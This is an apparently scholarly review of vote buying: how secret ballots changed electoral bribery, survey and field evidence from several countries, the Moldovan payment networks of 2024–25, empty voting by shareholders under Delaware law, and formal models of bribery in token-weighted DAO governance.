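In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) compared New York's turnout figures for 1870 to 1916 with a systematic reading of election stories in newspapers of the time. After the state adopted the secret ballot, reports of parties paying rural opponents to stay at home became more common. A Democratic state chairman explained that a party could no longer tell how a man voted inside the booth, but if he stayed at home "you know you have got the worth of your money". Newspaper reports are an imperfect measure, because editors chose what to print and many were loyal to a party, but the chairman's reasoning does not depend on them.

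The newspaper counts contained a puzzle. Payments meant to increase a party's own vote stayed about level, although secrecy should have reduced them. Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter (2014), in *Varieties of Clientelism*, traced this to a category that mixed several practices together. They separated four things a party can pay for:

| What the party pays for | Who receives the money | Effect on the party's lead | What the party has to check |
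|---|---|---|---|
| A changed vote | An opponent or undecided person who would vote anyway | Up to 2 votes | The choice on the ballot |
| Staying at home | An opponent or undecided person who would vote anyway | 1 vote | Who came to the polls |
| Turning up | A supporter who would otherwise stay at home | 1 vote | Who came to the polls |
| Turning up and voting for the party | A person with no wish to do either | 1 vote | Both |

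Suppose a party can spend $10 either to change the vote of a mild opponent or to bring out a supporter who would otherwise stay home. Changing the opponent's vote adds two votes to the party's lead, at $5 each, while the supporter adds only one, so the party pays the opponent. Now suppose secrecy triples the cost of changing a vote, because the party has to pay people to find out who took the money but voted the other way, and to punish them. Paying the opponent now costs $15 for each vote added to the lead, so the party pays the supporter instead. Secrecy therefore reduces payments for changing votes and increases payments for turning out, and a historian who adds the two together may see no change.

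Turnout is an indirect measure of vote buying, since people who voted only because they were paid should stop voting when the payments end. Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, tested this on American elections and attributed a 7-percentage-point fall in turnout to the secret ballot, after controlling for other changes in electoral law. Paying people to stay home would also lower turnout, so the fall does not show which kind of buying changed.

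A more serious objection to reading turnout this way comes from *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015), which compared two designs of secret official ballot in elections for state governor between 1870 and 1910. A "party column" ballot lists each party's candidates together, whereas an "office bloc" ballot groups candidates by office, so loyal party voters have to search for each one. Turnout fell significantly only in states that used the office bloc ballot. If vanishing bribes had caused the whole decline, turnout should have fallen under both designs. Some people may have stopped voting simply because they found the new ballot hard to use.

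Aidt and Jensen found further signs that secrecy was only part of the reason vote buying declined. In elections for governor in 48 states from 1870 to 1950, turnout fell with the secret ballot, as Heckelman had found, but it fell less in states with higher incomes, more schooling and larger urban populations. They inferred that vote buying had already declined there because richer voters cost more to bribe. For Britain, they compared the 1868 and 1874 elections in 74 single-seat constituencies. Turnout appeared to fall, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Politicians also seem to have accepted the secret ballot more readily once bribery had become expensive, so it is hard to tell how much of the later decline in vote buying the ballot itself caused.

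Other kinds of cheating partly replaced bribery and intimidation. Teorell and Kuo studied 465 petitions about elections to the US House of Representatives between 1860 and 1940. As states adopted the Australian ballot, accusations of bribery and intimidation became rarer, but accusations of padding the electoral roll and stuffing ballot boxes became more common. Petitions record what losers chose to allege, though a general change in their willingness to complain would not explain why some accusations rose while others fell.

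Before Chile adopted the Australian ballot in 1958, landowners could count on the votes of the people who lived and worked on their estates. Baland and Robinson, whose work Teorell and colleagues summarize, found that right-wing parties lost rural support after the change and that land became cheaper. Land had cost more because owning it brought control over tenants' votes. Landowners had this control mostly because their tenants depended on them, rather than because they bought individual votes, but the case is among the clearest evidence that ballot secrecy changed who won votes as well as how parties spent money.

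### How buyers work around secrecy

The simplest method is to break ballot secrecy. Parties in the Philippines have given voters carbon paper to copy their ballots, and parties in Italy have lent voters camera phones to photograph theirs. Until a 1994 reform outlawed the practice, officials at some polling places in India emptied the ballot boxes and counted the votes several times during the day, which let parties see how small groups had voted. These methods take effort, and voters can defeat some of them. For example, a voter who photographs a marked ballot may be able to ask for a replacement and vote differently.

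Party workers who know the voters can buy votes without proof of how people voted. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005) describes how parties in Argentina employ local brokers, residents who hand out food, medicine or money and keep track of their neighbors. At the time, the parties also printed their own ballot papers. One Peronist organizer described giving voters the party's paper in the taxi to the polling place and taking them straight to the queue, which left them little chance to swap it except inside the booth. Another said that you could tell a neighbor had voted against you if he could not look you in the eye.

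If broker and voter met only once, the voter could take the food and break the promise. Stokes modeled the relationship as a game that repeats at every election, in which a voter caught cheating loses future rewards. Suppose a broker brings a woman $10 worth of food at each election, and she slightly prefers the other party, so that voting against it costs her the equivalent of $3. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will find out how she voted, cheating saves her $3 now but loses her an average of $5 at the next election, so she keeps the bargain even if she looks only one election ahead. A committed opponent, who values voting for the other party at $20, would break it. The broker also has no reason to pay a committed supporter, who would vote for his party without the food, so the best targets are people with weak preferences.

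In vote buying, the voter's belief about whether the ballot is secret matters more than what the broker actually knows. In July and August 2003, Stokes and colleagues asked 2,000 adults in four Argentine provinces whether party workers could find out how someone in their neighborhood had voted, despite the secret ballot. About 37% thought they could, 51% thought they could not, and the rest did not know. One couple told the interviewers that everyone in their small town knew everyone, and in such a place a person who thinks party workers can find out may behave much as if the vote were public. Some people in rich countries also doubt that their ballot is secret. In one American survey, about a quarter of respondents thought that others could learn their vote.

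Nichter (2008), in *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?*, proposed that parties may give most of their gifts to supporters who might not otherwise vote. The party can then check who turns up without seeing how they vote. Nichter argued that Stokes's survey data fit this explanation better than the idea that parties pay people to change their votes, though he thought both practices existed in Argentina. Five Democratic Party workers in East St. Louis, Illinois, were prosecuted after they bought turnout in the 2004 election by offering poor residents cigarettes, beer, medicine or $5 to $10 to vote. One of them testified that people would have stayed at home without the gifts.

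Evidence from Peru suggests that who votes also affects how many votes parties try to buy. Voting there is compulsory, and in 2006 the government cut the fine for not voting from about $50 to as little as $6 in the poorest districts. Few people heard about the change. In a 2011 field experiment described by Gans-Morse and colleagues, the economist Leon told a randomly chosen group of voters about the lower fines. Turnout fell, and the incidence of vote buying fell by 20%. Fewer people with weak preferences voted, which left parties with fewer cheap votes to buy.

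Some people who sell their votes keep the bargain because they feel they should. Finan and Schechter (2012), in *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity*, studied villagers in Paraguay who had taken part in a game with real money. One player could send money to another, the experimenters increased the amount, and the second player decided how much to return. People who gave back more when they had received more counted as reciprocal. Finan and Schechter matched these results with a later survey on vote buying and found that parties had targeted the more reciprocal villagers. The parties relied on middlemen who knew the villagers personally and could judge who would feel obliged. This partly answers the claim that a rational seller takes the money and votes as he likes, because some sellers feel bound by the deal and a good middleman can identify them.

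All of these methods take a lot of labor. One Peronist organizer had about 40 voters in her neighborhood and ten bags of food to give them. At that ratio, a party would need 2,500 organizers to cover 100,000 voters, and all of them would know about the scheme. Voters also have to trust the organizers. In Lima, Stokes saw that residents of a working-class neighborhood were suspicious of a soup kitchen that a new party opened shortly before an election.

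### How common it is

Surveys that directly ask people whether someone tried to buy their vote can miss most vote buying. *Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias* (Gonzalez-Ocantos, Kiewiet de Jonge and colleagues, 2012) compared direct questions with a list experiment after Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group receives a short list of campaign activities and says how many occurred, without saying which. The other group receives the same list plus one item, a gift or favor in return for a vote. The difference between the two averages gives the share of people who received such an offer, without anyone having to admit it. For example, if the first group reports 2.00 activities on average and the second reports 2.24, about 24% of the second group counted the extra item.

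A list experiment in Nicaragua estimated that 24% of registered voters had been offered something for their vote, but only 2% reported an offer when asked directly in the same nationally representative survey. The people who hid offers were not a random group, so an analysis of who gets bribes may pick out the wrong people if it relies on direct answers. List experiments, however, produce noisy estimates and cannot identify individual recipients.

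Vanderbilt University surveyed more than 37,000 people across the Americas. In the 13 countries with compulsory voting, 10.9% said that they had sometimes or often been offered benefits for their votes, compared with 5.3% in the 11 countries where voting was optional. Because the survey asked about offers directly, the true figures are probably higher, and the comparison holds only if people in both groups were about equally willing to admit to an offer. In Nigeria in 2007, interviewers asked 2,410 people about vote buying in general, and 70% said it happened all or most of the time during elections. Nearly 40% said that a close friend or relative had received an offer. People can report a friend's offer more easily than their own, but several respondents may have had the same friend in mind.

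These surveys count how many people received offers, not how many votes changed as a result. A voter may refuse an offer, accept it and vote as planned, or already support the party that made it. Most surveys do not ask what the party wanted in return, so they combine payments for turning out, staying home and switching parties into one number.

### Whether it changes results

*Is Vote Buying Effective?* (Vicente, 2014) studies São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the west coast of Africa where cash for votes is common enough to have a local name, "banho". Because researchers cannot ethically bribe voters in a real election, Vicente tested the effect of a campaign against vote buying. Before an election, the campaign distributed leaflets in randomly chosen areas, urging people to vote according to their conscience. Vicente interviewed the same people before and after the vote and compared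 official results between areas with and without the campaign.

Where the campaign took place, the money offered had less influence on how people said they voted. Turnout fell and the incumbent did better. Vicente concluded that vote buying had been raising turnout and helping challengers overcome the incumbent's advantages. An incumbent can reward supporters with jobs and projects, and cash gives a challenger something to offer immediately.

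The study measures the effect of the leaflets, and the effect of the bribes must be inferred from it. A campaign about corruption could discourage people from voting for other reasons, or improve their opinion of the government in office. Choosing the areas at random still rules out the most common problem in this literature, that parties spend money where they already expect a certain result.

### Moldova's elections of 2024 and 2025

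On October 20, 2024, Moldovans voted in the first round of a presidential election and in a referendum on adding the goal of joining the European Union to the constitution. Moldova's police said that a network linked to Ilan Shor, a businessman who had fled to Russia after a conviction for bank fraud, had sent about $39 million to more than 130,000 people in the weeks before the vote, or roughly $300 each. Moldova has fewer than three million people. The money went through accounts at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under Western sanctions, and organizers recruited and instructed people on the messaging app Telegram, partly through chatbots. Shor publicly offered money on Telegram to people who joined his campaign against the EU proposal. He has denied wrongdoing.

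The referendum passed with 50.35% of the vote, a margin of about 10,500 out of nearly 1.5 million. If one in ten of the alleged recipients changed sides for the money, the margin moved by about 26,000. Some recipients were presumably opposed to the EU already, and others may have taken the money and voted yes. Because the ballot was secret, Shor's organizers could not check how recipients voted, and investigators cannot count the votes he gained. The side he supported lost the referendum, and the presidential candidate he opposed least lost the second round in November.

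The network also had the old problem of broken promises. At a polling station for residents of the breakaway region of Transnistria, BBC journalists heard a woman who had just voted ask where she would get her money. She told them the man who had sent her was no longer answering his phone.

Police reported similar networks before the parliamentary election of September 2025. An undercover BBC reporter joined one that offered money through the same bank for posting political propaganda, which is paid campaigning rather than vote buying. The governing pro-European party won about half the vote and kept its majority. By then police had fined thousands of people for accepting money in the 2024 votes. In August 2025 a court sentenced Evghenia Guțul, the governor of the Gagauzia region, to seven years in prison for channeling illegal money from Russia to Shor's former party. She called the case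 political. Her conviction was for illegal party financing, not for paying voters. Shor remained in Russia.

Digital payment mainly makes vote buying easier to coordinate. A party that once needed a person on every street can send instructions to 100,000 phones and pay the recipients from one office, although the Moldovan network still used local organizers. Digital payment also removes the need to carry cash across a border. But a bank cannot make a transfer conditional on a vote it cannot see, so the buyer or the seller still has to trust the other. Phones also make it easier to photograph a ballot, which helps the buyer check the vote, but a photograph taken before the ballot goes into the box does not prove which ballot went in.

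Detection became easier in one respect, because bank accounts, phone numbers and chat histories are all evidence, while a broker who hands over cash leaves little behind. Moldovan police could estimate the number of recipients because the payments had left records, and Telegram blocked some of the network's channels and chat accounts for users in Moldova before the referendum. Punishment is now uneven because Moldovan courts can reach the people who took the money but not the man accused of paying them.

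### How far the classical claim holds

The evidence supports a narrower claim about secret-ballot elections than the one Austgen and colleagues made. A secret ballot prevents a buyer from cheaply and reliably changing enough votes to be sure of winning a large election. Parties can still pay for turnout or abstention, which they can observe, and they can buy votes from neighbors who believe someone is watching or who feel obligated. In a close or local race, that may be enough to win. In 2016, a federal jury in Kentucky convicted two officials of buying votes in a 2014 county election.

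Incomes, law enforcement and the labor cost of brokers also limit vote buying, alongside ballot secrecy. Rising incomes made votes more expensive before many governments adopted the secret ballot. In Brazil, more than a million people signed a petition in 1999 for a tougher law on electoral gifts, and prosecutors later used the law against nearly 700 politicians. The labor cost of brokers limits the remaining vote buying, but messaging apps and instant transfers are reducing that cost. A country with a secret ballot, poor voters and weak courts may therefore have a lot of bribery, while a rich country with gaps in ballot secrecy, as Sweden had, may have very little.

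Postal voting weakens ballot secrecy. A person who votes at home can show the completed ballot to a buyer, or sign it and let the buyer fill it in, and the buyer can then post the envelope. Online voting from home has the same problem, because no official can keep a second person out of the room. Estonia lets citizens vote online in national elections, but they can vote again later and only the last vote counts, so a buyer who watches one vote cannot be sure that it will stand. The chance to vote again does not help a voter who is watched constantly until the polls close, or one who hands over the identity card and codes needed to vote.

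## Vote buying by shareholders

Someone buying votes in an election has to work around the secret ballot, whereas someone buying shareholder votes can often acquire the votes and cast them directly. Shareholder votes are weighted and tradable like token votes, but no blockchain is involved and the owners are identifiable. If a form of vote buying works at companies as well as in DAOs, blockchains are probably not the cause.

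### Borrowing a vote

Shareholders can vote at a company meeting if they owned shares on an earlier day, called the record date. A DAO's snapshot block serves the same purpose. *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, 2007) found a median gap of 54 days between the record date and the meeting at American companies in the late 1990s. British rules allowed no more than 48 hours.

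Investors can also borrow shares, usually to bet on a fall in the price. The borrower hands over cash as collateral and becomes the full owner until the loan ends. The lender gets the same number of shares back, plus the value of any dividends, so the lender still gains or loses as the price moves. But the borrower has no practical way to return a vote. Anyone who borrows shares over the record date and returns them the next day therefore has votes without a financial stake. Hu and Black (2006) called this "empty voting" in *The New Vote Buying*.

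Someone who borrows shares casts the vote directly, unlike someone who bribes a shareholder, but the economics are much the same. The lender collects a small fee, bears the loss if the vote damages the company, and can vote as usual at the next meeting.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $20 each. A fund owns 1 million of them and borrows 8 million more, worth $160 million, for five trading days around the record date. It puts up about $163 million in cash as collateral, which it gets back when it returns the shares. At the average rate that Christoffersen and colleagues observed, about $8.16 a day per $1 million of shares, the loan costs roughly $6,500. If 75 million shares vote at the meeting, the fund casts 12% of the votes with a 1% economic stake in the company.

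Suppose the company is voting on a takeover that would lower its share price by $1, and the fund would make $3 million on its shares in the firm being bought. If the takeover goes through, the fund loses $1 million on its own shares in the company, for a net gain of $2 million. The lenders lose $8 million and receive at most $6,500 in fees. The remaining holders lose $91 million.

*Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2007) collects more than 25 known or rumored cases of investors separating votes from financial stakes. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners, which held about 1% of the property company British Land, borrowed another 8% just before the record date and voted over 9% in favor of breaking the company up. In 2004 the hedge fund Perry owned 7 million shares of King Pharmaceuticals, which Mylan Laboratories had agreed to buy.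 Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan and used derivatives to pass the financial risk on those shares to others. It could then vote for the deal, and the more Mylan overpaid, the more Perry would earn. Before any vote took place, Mylan dropped the purchase because of accounting problems at King.

The worst case for other shareholders came from Hong Kong in 2006. Henderson Land offered to buy out the minority holders of Henderson Investment at a premium. Votes from about 2.5% of all shares were enough to block the offer, and holders of 2.7% voted against it. The share price fell 17%. A hedge fund had apparently borrowed shares, voted them against the offer, and then bet on the price fall, knowing it was coming.

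These funds cast the votes themselves under standard financial contracts, so they did not need to inspect anyone's ballot or trust a seller's promise. Because votes were weighted, they also did not need to find thousands of sellers. Transferable, weighted votes can therefore remove three of the five obstacles (unverifiable votes, buyers who may not pay, and the difficulty of coordination) without a public ledger or smart contract.

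### What a shareholder's vote costs

Christoffersen and colleagues measured the price of votes using records of about a quarter of a million share loans that one large American custodian bank made between November 1998 and October 1999. People borrow shares for many reasons, but borrowers get a vote only if the loan covers the record date. The researchers therefore compared lending on 6,764 record dates with lending on the ten trading days before and after.

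The bank lent an average of 0.22% of a company's shares on an ordinary day and 0.275% on the record date. The increase was about twice as large at the 3,000 or so largest companies. Across the 2,318 record dates with usable prices, borrowing cost only 0.0064 percentage points a year more than on surrounding days, which is well under a dollar a day for $1 million of shares. The paper concluded that the average vote sells for zero.

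They explained this by differences in knowledge. Shareholders who do not know how to vote let their votes pass to investors who know more and want the same thing, a higher share price. They found more vote borrowing at companies where investors seemed unequally informed, and at poorly performing companies when the vote was close. Borrowing was also associated with opposition to management. In Britain, an industry service warned investors about proposals that broke governance guidelines, and those warnings reduced borrowing, perhaps because shareholders then knew how to vote.

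The zero price is also consistent with less flattering explanations. A vote that is unlikely to decide the outcome is worth almost nothing to its owner, as in the models of bribery, even if the votes together are worth a great deal. Lenders may also have been inattentive. American companies sent out their proposals an average of three weeks after the record date, so many lenders gave up votes before they knew what the vote was about. In a survey of large institutional investors, 70% said they rarely or never recalled shares just to vote them. About 90% of listed shares were also plentiful enough to lend at the same low rate, so extra demand did not push up the price. The loan records do not show how borrowers voted, so they cannot establish which explanation is right.

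Later studies suggest that some investors do value votes. Fos and Holderness (2022), in *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders*, found across more than 100,000 record dates that prices fall and trading surges when new buyers no longer receive the vote. They took this as a sign that activist investors had been buying shares for the votes. Christoffersen and colleagues had found no unusual trading in their much smaller sample. Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess, who also studied share lending, concluded that institutions value their votes and use them to influence how companies are run.

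Votes cost far more when control of a company is at stake. Optimizer Online's *Sell your proxy votes* reports that Allen Media Group offered $28.58 for each voting share of the media company Paramount Global and $21.53 for each non-voting share, a premium of about a third. The premium buys a vote at every future meeting, so it is not comparable to the price of one borrowed vote. But it shows that a near-zero price at an ordinary meeting does not indicate what a company's votes are worth as a block.

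*A new marketplace is letting investors sell their votes* (2024), a Wall Street Journal report published in January, described the Shareholder Vote Exchange, an attempt to let small investors sell their votes openly. One of the exchange's advisers presented selling votes as extra income from something people waste, since individual investors vote only about 30% of their shares. By April, Levine's *Shareholder Vote Exchange* (2024) described it in the past tense, as "a financial novelty item".

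### Should shareholders be able to sell?

The main argument against vote selling is that votes are worth little to individual shareholders but a great deal to shareholders as a group. Hu and Black describe a buyer who offers to pay for votes only until she has a majority. Shareholders rush to sell, even for very little, because they fear being left with worthless votes.

They put this in mathematical terms with the Shapley value, a measure of how likely a voter is to be pivotal. If one large holder has a fraction x of the n votes and everyone else is tiny, each remaining vote has a value of

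(1 − 2x) / (n(1 − x)²)

With no large holder, the value of a small holder's vote is 1/n. It falls to 89% of that when the large holder has 25% of the votes, 33% at 45%, and zero at 50%. The more votes the buyer collects, the less the remaining holders lose by selling. This effect lowers share prices less, because the vote is normally a small part of a share's value. Buying votes without shares also makes control cheap enough to attract someone who means to loot the company.

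Cheap control can be useful, however. In 1964 Henry Manne argued that a capable manager who cannot afford half the shares might be able to afford half the votes. Some formal models support this argument, but they assume an open contest in which the current managers and the challenger bid at the same time. Hu and Black objected that real buyers can collect votes quietly, at any time, and keep them. They suspected that insiders would usually keep control at companies that offer large private gains. They were more sympathetic to borrowing like Laxey's, because a holder of 1% normally has little reason to fight managers on everyone else's behalf, and extra votes make the effort worthwhile. The information argument is that votes should go to people who know how to use them, but it works only if borrowers want what the lenders want, and Perry's interest in Mylan was opposed to that of other shareholders.

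The law professor Jill Fisch doubted that empty voting mattered much. She told Scott (2007), a reporter for the radio program Marketplace, that it works only when a vote is binding, as with mergers and board elections, and that managers can ignore most shareholder votes. Her argument does not apply to DAOs that vote on the blockchain, where a smart contract can carry out whatever passes.

### What the law allows

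Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have dealt with vote buying repeatedly. The leading case, *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), concerned the airline Texas International, which wanted to reorganize. Its largest shareholder, Jet Capital, could block the plan and intended to, because the plan would have cost it about $800,000 in tax. The airline lent Jet Capital $3.3 million on easy terms to help it avoid the tax, and Jet Capital dropped its opposition.

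The Delaware Court of Chancery agreed that this was vote buying, which it defined as a deal in which a stockholder, for a personal benefit, "votes as directed by the offeror". Older rulings had voided such deals on the theory that shareholders are entitled to one another's independent judgment. The court called that theory outdated for companies with many scattered owners. It held that vote buying is illegal in itself only if the aim is to defraud other shareholders or deprive them of their say. Other vote buying must still pass a test of fairness because it is so easy to abuse. A majority of the independent shareholders had approved the loan after full disclosure, so the vote-buying claim failed.

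In *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz* (2010), two groups were fighting for control of EMAK's board. Donald Kurz's side was 116,325 votes short when he paid a former employee, Peter Boutros, $225,000 for the financial interest in 150,000 shares and a permanent right to vote them. He paid $1.50 a share when the market price was about $0.95. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not improper vote buying, because Kurz had taken on all the financial risk along with the votes. But by the same reasoning he had in effect bought the shares, and Boutros's contract barred him from transferring them until 2011. The votes therefore did not count, and Kurz's side lost its majority.

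The court therefore mainly asked whether the person casting the vote bears the consequences. Under that test, buying tokens outright would be acceptable, but paying a token holder for a vote would be suspect. Courts scrutinize insiders more closely. Zeberkiewicz (2008), a corporate lawyer, read the 2008 Delaware case *Portnoy v. Cryo-Cell* to mean that directors who use company assets to secure votes may have to prove the deal entirely fair, but that a fully disclosed offer of a board seat is not enough to trigger that requirement.

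Since 2009, Delaware law has also let a board set a later record date for voting than for notice of the meeting, which shortens the period in which someone can sell shares and still vote them. In March 2025 the state amended its rules on transactions in which insiders have a conflict of interest, and on shareholders' access to company records. The state's Supreme Court upheld these amendments in February 2026, according to Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). The 2025 amendments matter mainly for deals with insiders like the one in *Schreiber*, and for shareholders looking for evidence of such deals.

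The law's deterrent effect is limited. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a 2001 review which found that courts had not struck down any alleged case of vote buying since *Schreiber*. US federal rules restrict borrowing shares to vote them, but with exemptions, and Britain had no equivalent restriction.

### Turnout and concentration compared

Idle votes matter much more in DAOs than in companies. Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2024), in *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, studied 2,988 proposals from 216 DAOs on Snapshot, an off-chain voting platform. They kept only the quarter of each DAO's proposals that drew the most votes. Even so, average turnout was 6.3% of eligible votes, compared with 70% to 80% at American public companies.

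They also found that DAO voting was more concentrated. The largest voter cast 37.5% of the votes on an average proposal, and voters with more than 5% of the votes together cast 75.7%. At public companies, the largest shareholder owns about 26% of the stock on average, and shareholders with more than 5% together own 39%. However, the DAO figures are shares of the votes cast, and the company figures are shares of all the stock, so the table shows both measures for DAOs and companies. The entries marked "about" are rough conversions that assume 6.3% turnout in DAOs and 75% turnout at companies, with every large shareholder voting.

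| | Share of all possible votes | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Company: largest shareholder | 26% | about 35% |
| DAO: largest voter | about 2.4% | 37.5% |
| Company: all shareholders above 5% | 39% | about 52% |
| DAO: all voters above 5% | about 4.8% | 75.7% |

By the same measure, the largest voter in a DAO is about as dominant as the largest shareholder in a company, but with only a small fraction of the tokens. At 6.3% turnout, a voter needs only about 0.3% of eligible tokens to cast 5% of the votes, whereas the company figure counts only people who own 5% of the company.

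A vote buyer can approach a handful of large voters or look for holders who never vote. In an average DAO, idle tokens worth just over 6.3% of the eligible votes could outvote everyone who normally takes part. At a company with 75% turnout, all the idle shares together could not outvote the shareholders who do vote. The clearest measured difference between DAOs and companies is the low turnout in DAOs, rather than an unusually dominant largest voter.

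Cong and colleagues also found that trading in governance tokens rose 16.8% in the month before a proposal, and that the accounts of top voters and the people who manage proposals traded much more heavily. They treated this as evidence that large voters accumulate votes. The trading is evidence that they bought tokens, not that they bribed other voters, and Cong and colleagues acknowledged that some of the transfers may be between accounts with the same owner.

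### Protections that depend on knowing who people are

Securities rules in the United States and New Zealand, among other countries, require shareholders to disclose a holding once it reaches about 5% of a public company. Investors have found ways around these rules. In 2001 Perry sold its shares in the New Zealand company Rubicon to two banks, kept the financial interest through contracts with them, and stopped reporting its stake. A year later it took the shares back and revealed a 16% holding just before a shareholder meeting. The New Zealand courts let Perry vote the shares.

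A blockchain reveals holdings faster and more completely, since anyone can look up the balance of any account. But a buyer can spread tokens over many accounts, and nothing on the ledger connects them. Cong and colleagues identified many top voters from names the voters had attached to their accounts or statements they had published as delegates. At the lending service Compound, the largest voter was the investment firm a16z, the second was Compound's chief technology officer, and the third was a community member known only as TennisBowling. Such disclosure is voluntary, and someone planning to buy votes would presumably avoid it.

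Directors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, so courts examine their use of company money to win votes. The people who manage proposals in a DAO are probably members of its core team, but they may be anonymous. Cong and colleagues estimated that those who bought tokens before a proposal appeared earned 9.5% more, after adjusting for market movements, than they would have by buying shortly afterward. They attributed this to inside information and pointed to the lack of regulatory oversight. A director of a listed company who traded on inside information would risk prosecution.

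Courts and regulators can also cancel votes or challenge a deal after the fact. In 2006 Sears Holdings made an offer for the minority shares of Sears Canada and revised it to suit the tax plans of two banks that held some of those shares. The Ontario Securities Commission found that this gave the banks more than other shareholders received, and barred them from voting those shares. The offer then narrowly failed, and one bank's votes would have saved it. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery refuses to lift a status quo order* describes a 2023 suit in which shareholders of the cinema chain AMC alleged that the board had bought votes through a deal with an investor, Antara. The litigation lasted until May 2024, when the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the lower court's judgment in *In re AMC Entertainment Holdings, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2024).

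These remedies work only if an official can find out who cast a vote and why, and can still undo the result. The fight over EMAK took four months from the delivery of the votes to the Supreme Court's ruling. At Uniswap, anyone can execute a proposal two days after it passes. Many DAOs let someone cancel a proposal before it is executed, but once a contract has sent the treasury to an anonymous account, a court has no identified person to order to return the money. Courts can reach large voters who use their real names, but a buyer who wanted to avoid the courts would have most reason not to approach those voters.

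## Models of bribery in token-weighted voting

Delaware judges ask whether the person casting a vote bears its consequences. Token holders do bear them, but each bears only a small part.

### A small share of the harm

*Votes as buy orders* (Buterin, 2021), a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives a numerical example of this. Suppose an attacker wants to pass a proposal that would gain the attacker 20,000 points and make each of 1,000 voters lose 100 points. Each voter has a 1% chance of casting the decisive vote, so a voter who supports the attacker loses 1 point on average. The attacker offers 5 points per vote.

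| Choice | Result for the voter | Expected result for the other 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bribe | +5 − 1 = +4 | −999 |
| Refuse it | 0 | 0 |

Every voter takes the bribe, so the attacker pays 5,000 points and gains 20,000, while the voters together lose 100,000. One commenter objected that the 1% chance of casting the deciding vote depends on how a voter expects everyone else to vote. But if the result doesn't look close, the expected loss from selling the vote is even smaller, which strengthens Buterin's conclusion. The bribe is also worth taking if the other 999 voters toss coins, because the chance of being decisive is then about 2.5% and the expected loss is 2.5 points, less than the 5-point bribe.

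Buterin attributed the problem to voters being accountable collectively but not individually. Someone who votes for a bad proposal loses no more than someone who votes against it.

A vote buyer can also disguise the bribe. An exchange might pay interest to customers who deposit a governance token, then vote with the deposited tokens in its own interest. Or an attacker might buy tokens and short the same number, which means betting that their price will fall. The attacker keeps the votes and loses nothing if the price drops. The people on the other side of the bet collect interest for holding a synthetic asset, which follows the token's price but carries no vote. Wrapping has a similar effect. A holder deposits tokens in a smart contract and receives a tradable substitute, keeping the financial stake while whoever controls the contract has the votes.

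In another 2021 essay, *Moving beyond coin voting governance*, Buterin argued that DAOs should stop relying on token voting in its present form. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him describing a governance token as "a bundle of two rights merged into one asset", a financial interest and a vote. He warned that lending the token separates them, according to FXStreet's *Vitalik thinks token based decentralized governance is holding DeFi back* (2021). This separation is the empty voting that Hu and Black described at companies.

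### Bribe prices and voting blocs

Austgen and colleagues built a formal model of bribery in DAOs. Each holder gains an amount of money, util, if a vote goes the way they want, and loses the same amount if it does not. Persuading a holder to switch sides costs the buyer

max(2 · util + ε, 0)

where ε is a small constant. The 2 is there because a changed result takes the holder from +util to −util. A holder who would be $500 better off if a proposal failed and $500 worse off if it passed would sell a yes vote for just over $1,000. Holders who barely care about the result, with util no larger than ε in either direction, count as apathetic and sell for almost nothing.

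The buyer has to bring the yes votes above a share q of all tokens, typically half. This guarantees the result however everyone else votes, so it is more than a buyer needs when turnout is low. In an example from Austgen and colleagues, half the tokens do not vote and the non-whale voters favor a proposal by two to one, but whales with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it.

To measure decentralization, the model groups together holders who prefer the same result in every vote. Apathetic holders form one more group. Voting-bloc entropy is then

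−log₂(tokens in the largest bloc ÷ all tokens)

The measure is 1 if the largest bloc has half the tokens, 2 if it has a quarter, and about 4.3 if it has 5%. A higher number means a more decentralized DAO. Unlike a count of accounts, the measure does not change when a large holder spreads tokens over a thousand accounts, because the accounts all belong to one bloc.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so in 2025 Fábrega and colleagues estimated entropy from voting records, sorting voters into three groups. Their averages for seven DAOs range from 0.54 at Aave, a lending service, to 0.99 at Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum. At these values, the largest bloc holds roughly 69% and 50% of the tokens, respectively. Entropy cannot exceed 1.58 with three groups, and Fábrega and colleagues cautioned against using it to compare DAOs.

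Austgen and colleagues proved four theorems about bribery. In the table, T is the total number of tokens and B is the number in the largest bloc.

| Theorem | Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | Successful bribery makes a DAO less decentralized | Entropy falls |
| 3.8 | A buyer who belongs to the DAO must bribe holders of more tokens when entropy is higher | Tokens needed = qT − B |
| 3.9 | An outside buyer must bribe more players when entropy is higher | Players needed = qT ÷ B |
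| 3.10 | Under quadratic voting, the same budget controls a larger share of the votes if some small holders do not raise their price | f < f′, where f is the share controlled under one token, one vote and f′ the share under quadratic voting |

They also argued in prose that small holders cost less per token to bribe than large ones, because a large holder is more likely to decide the result. They concluded that decentralization "*decreases* the cost" of bribing a DAO, but later in the paper they wrote that the cost rises with decentralization. Both can be true if decentralization reduces the money needed for bribes but increases the effort of reaching people.

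### One whale or a thousand small holders

Two hypothetical DAOs each have a million tokens, worth $10 apiece. In both, a proposal would lower the value of every token by $1, and it passes if more than half of all tokens vote for it. In the whale DAO, one person has 600,000 tokens and 400 people have 1,000 each. In the dispersed DAO, 1,000 people have 1,000 each. No two people in either DAO have the same interests, so each person is a separate bloc.

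| | Whale DAO | Dispersed DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Voting-bloc entropy | 0.74 | 9.97 |
| People to bribe | 1 | 501 |
| Cost by the model's formula | $600,000 | $501,000 |
| Formula cost per token | $1 | $1 |
| Cost if holders allow for pivotality | $600,000 | about $12,600 |
| That cost per token | $1 | about 2.5 cents |

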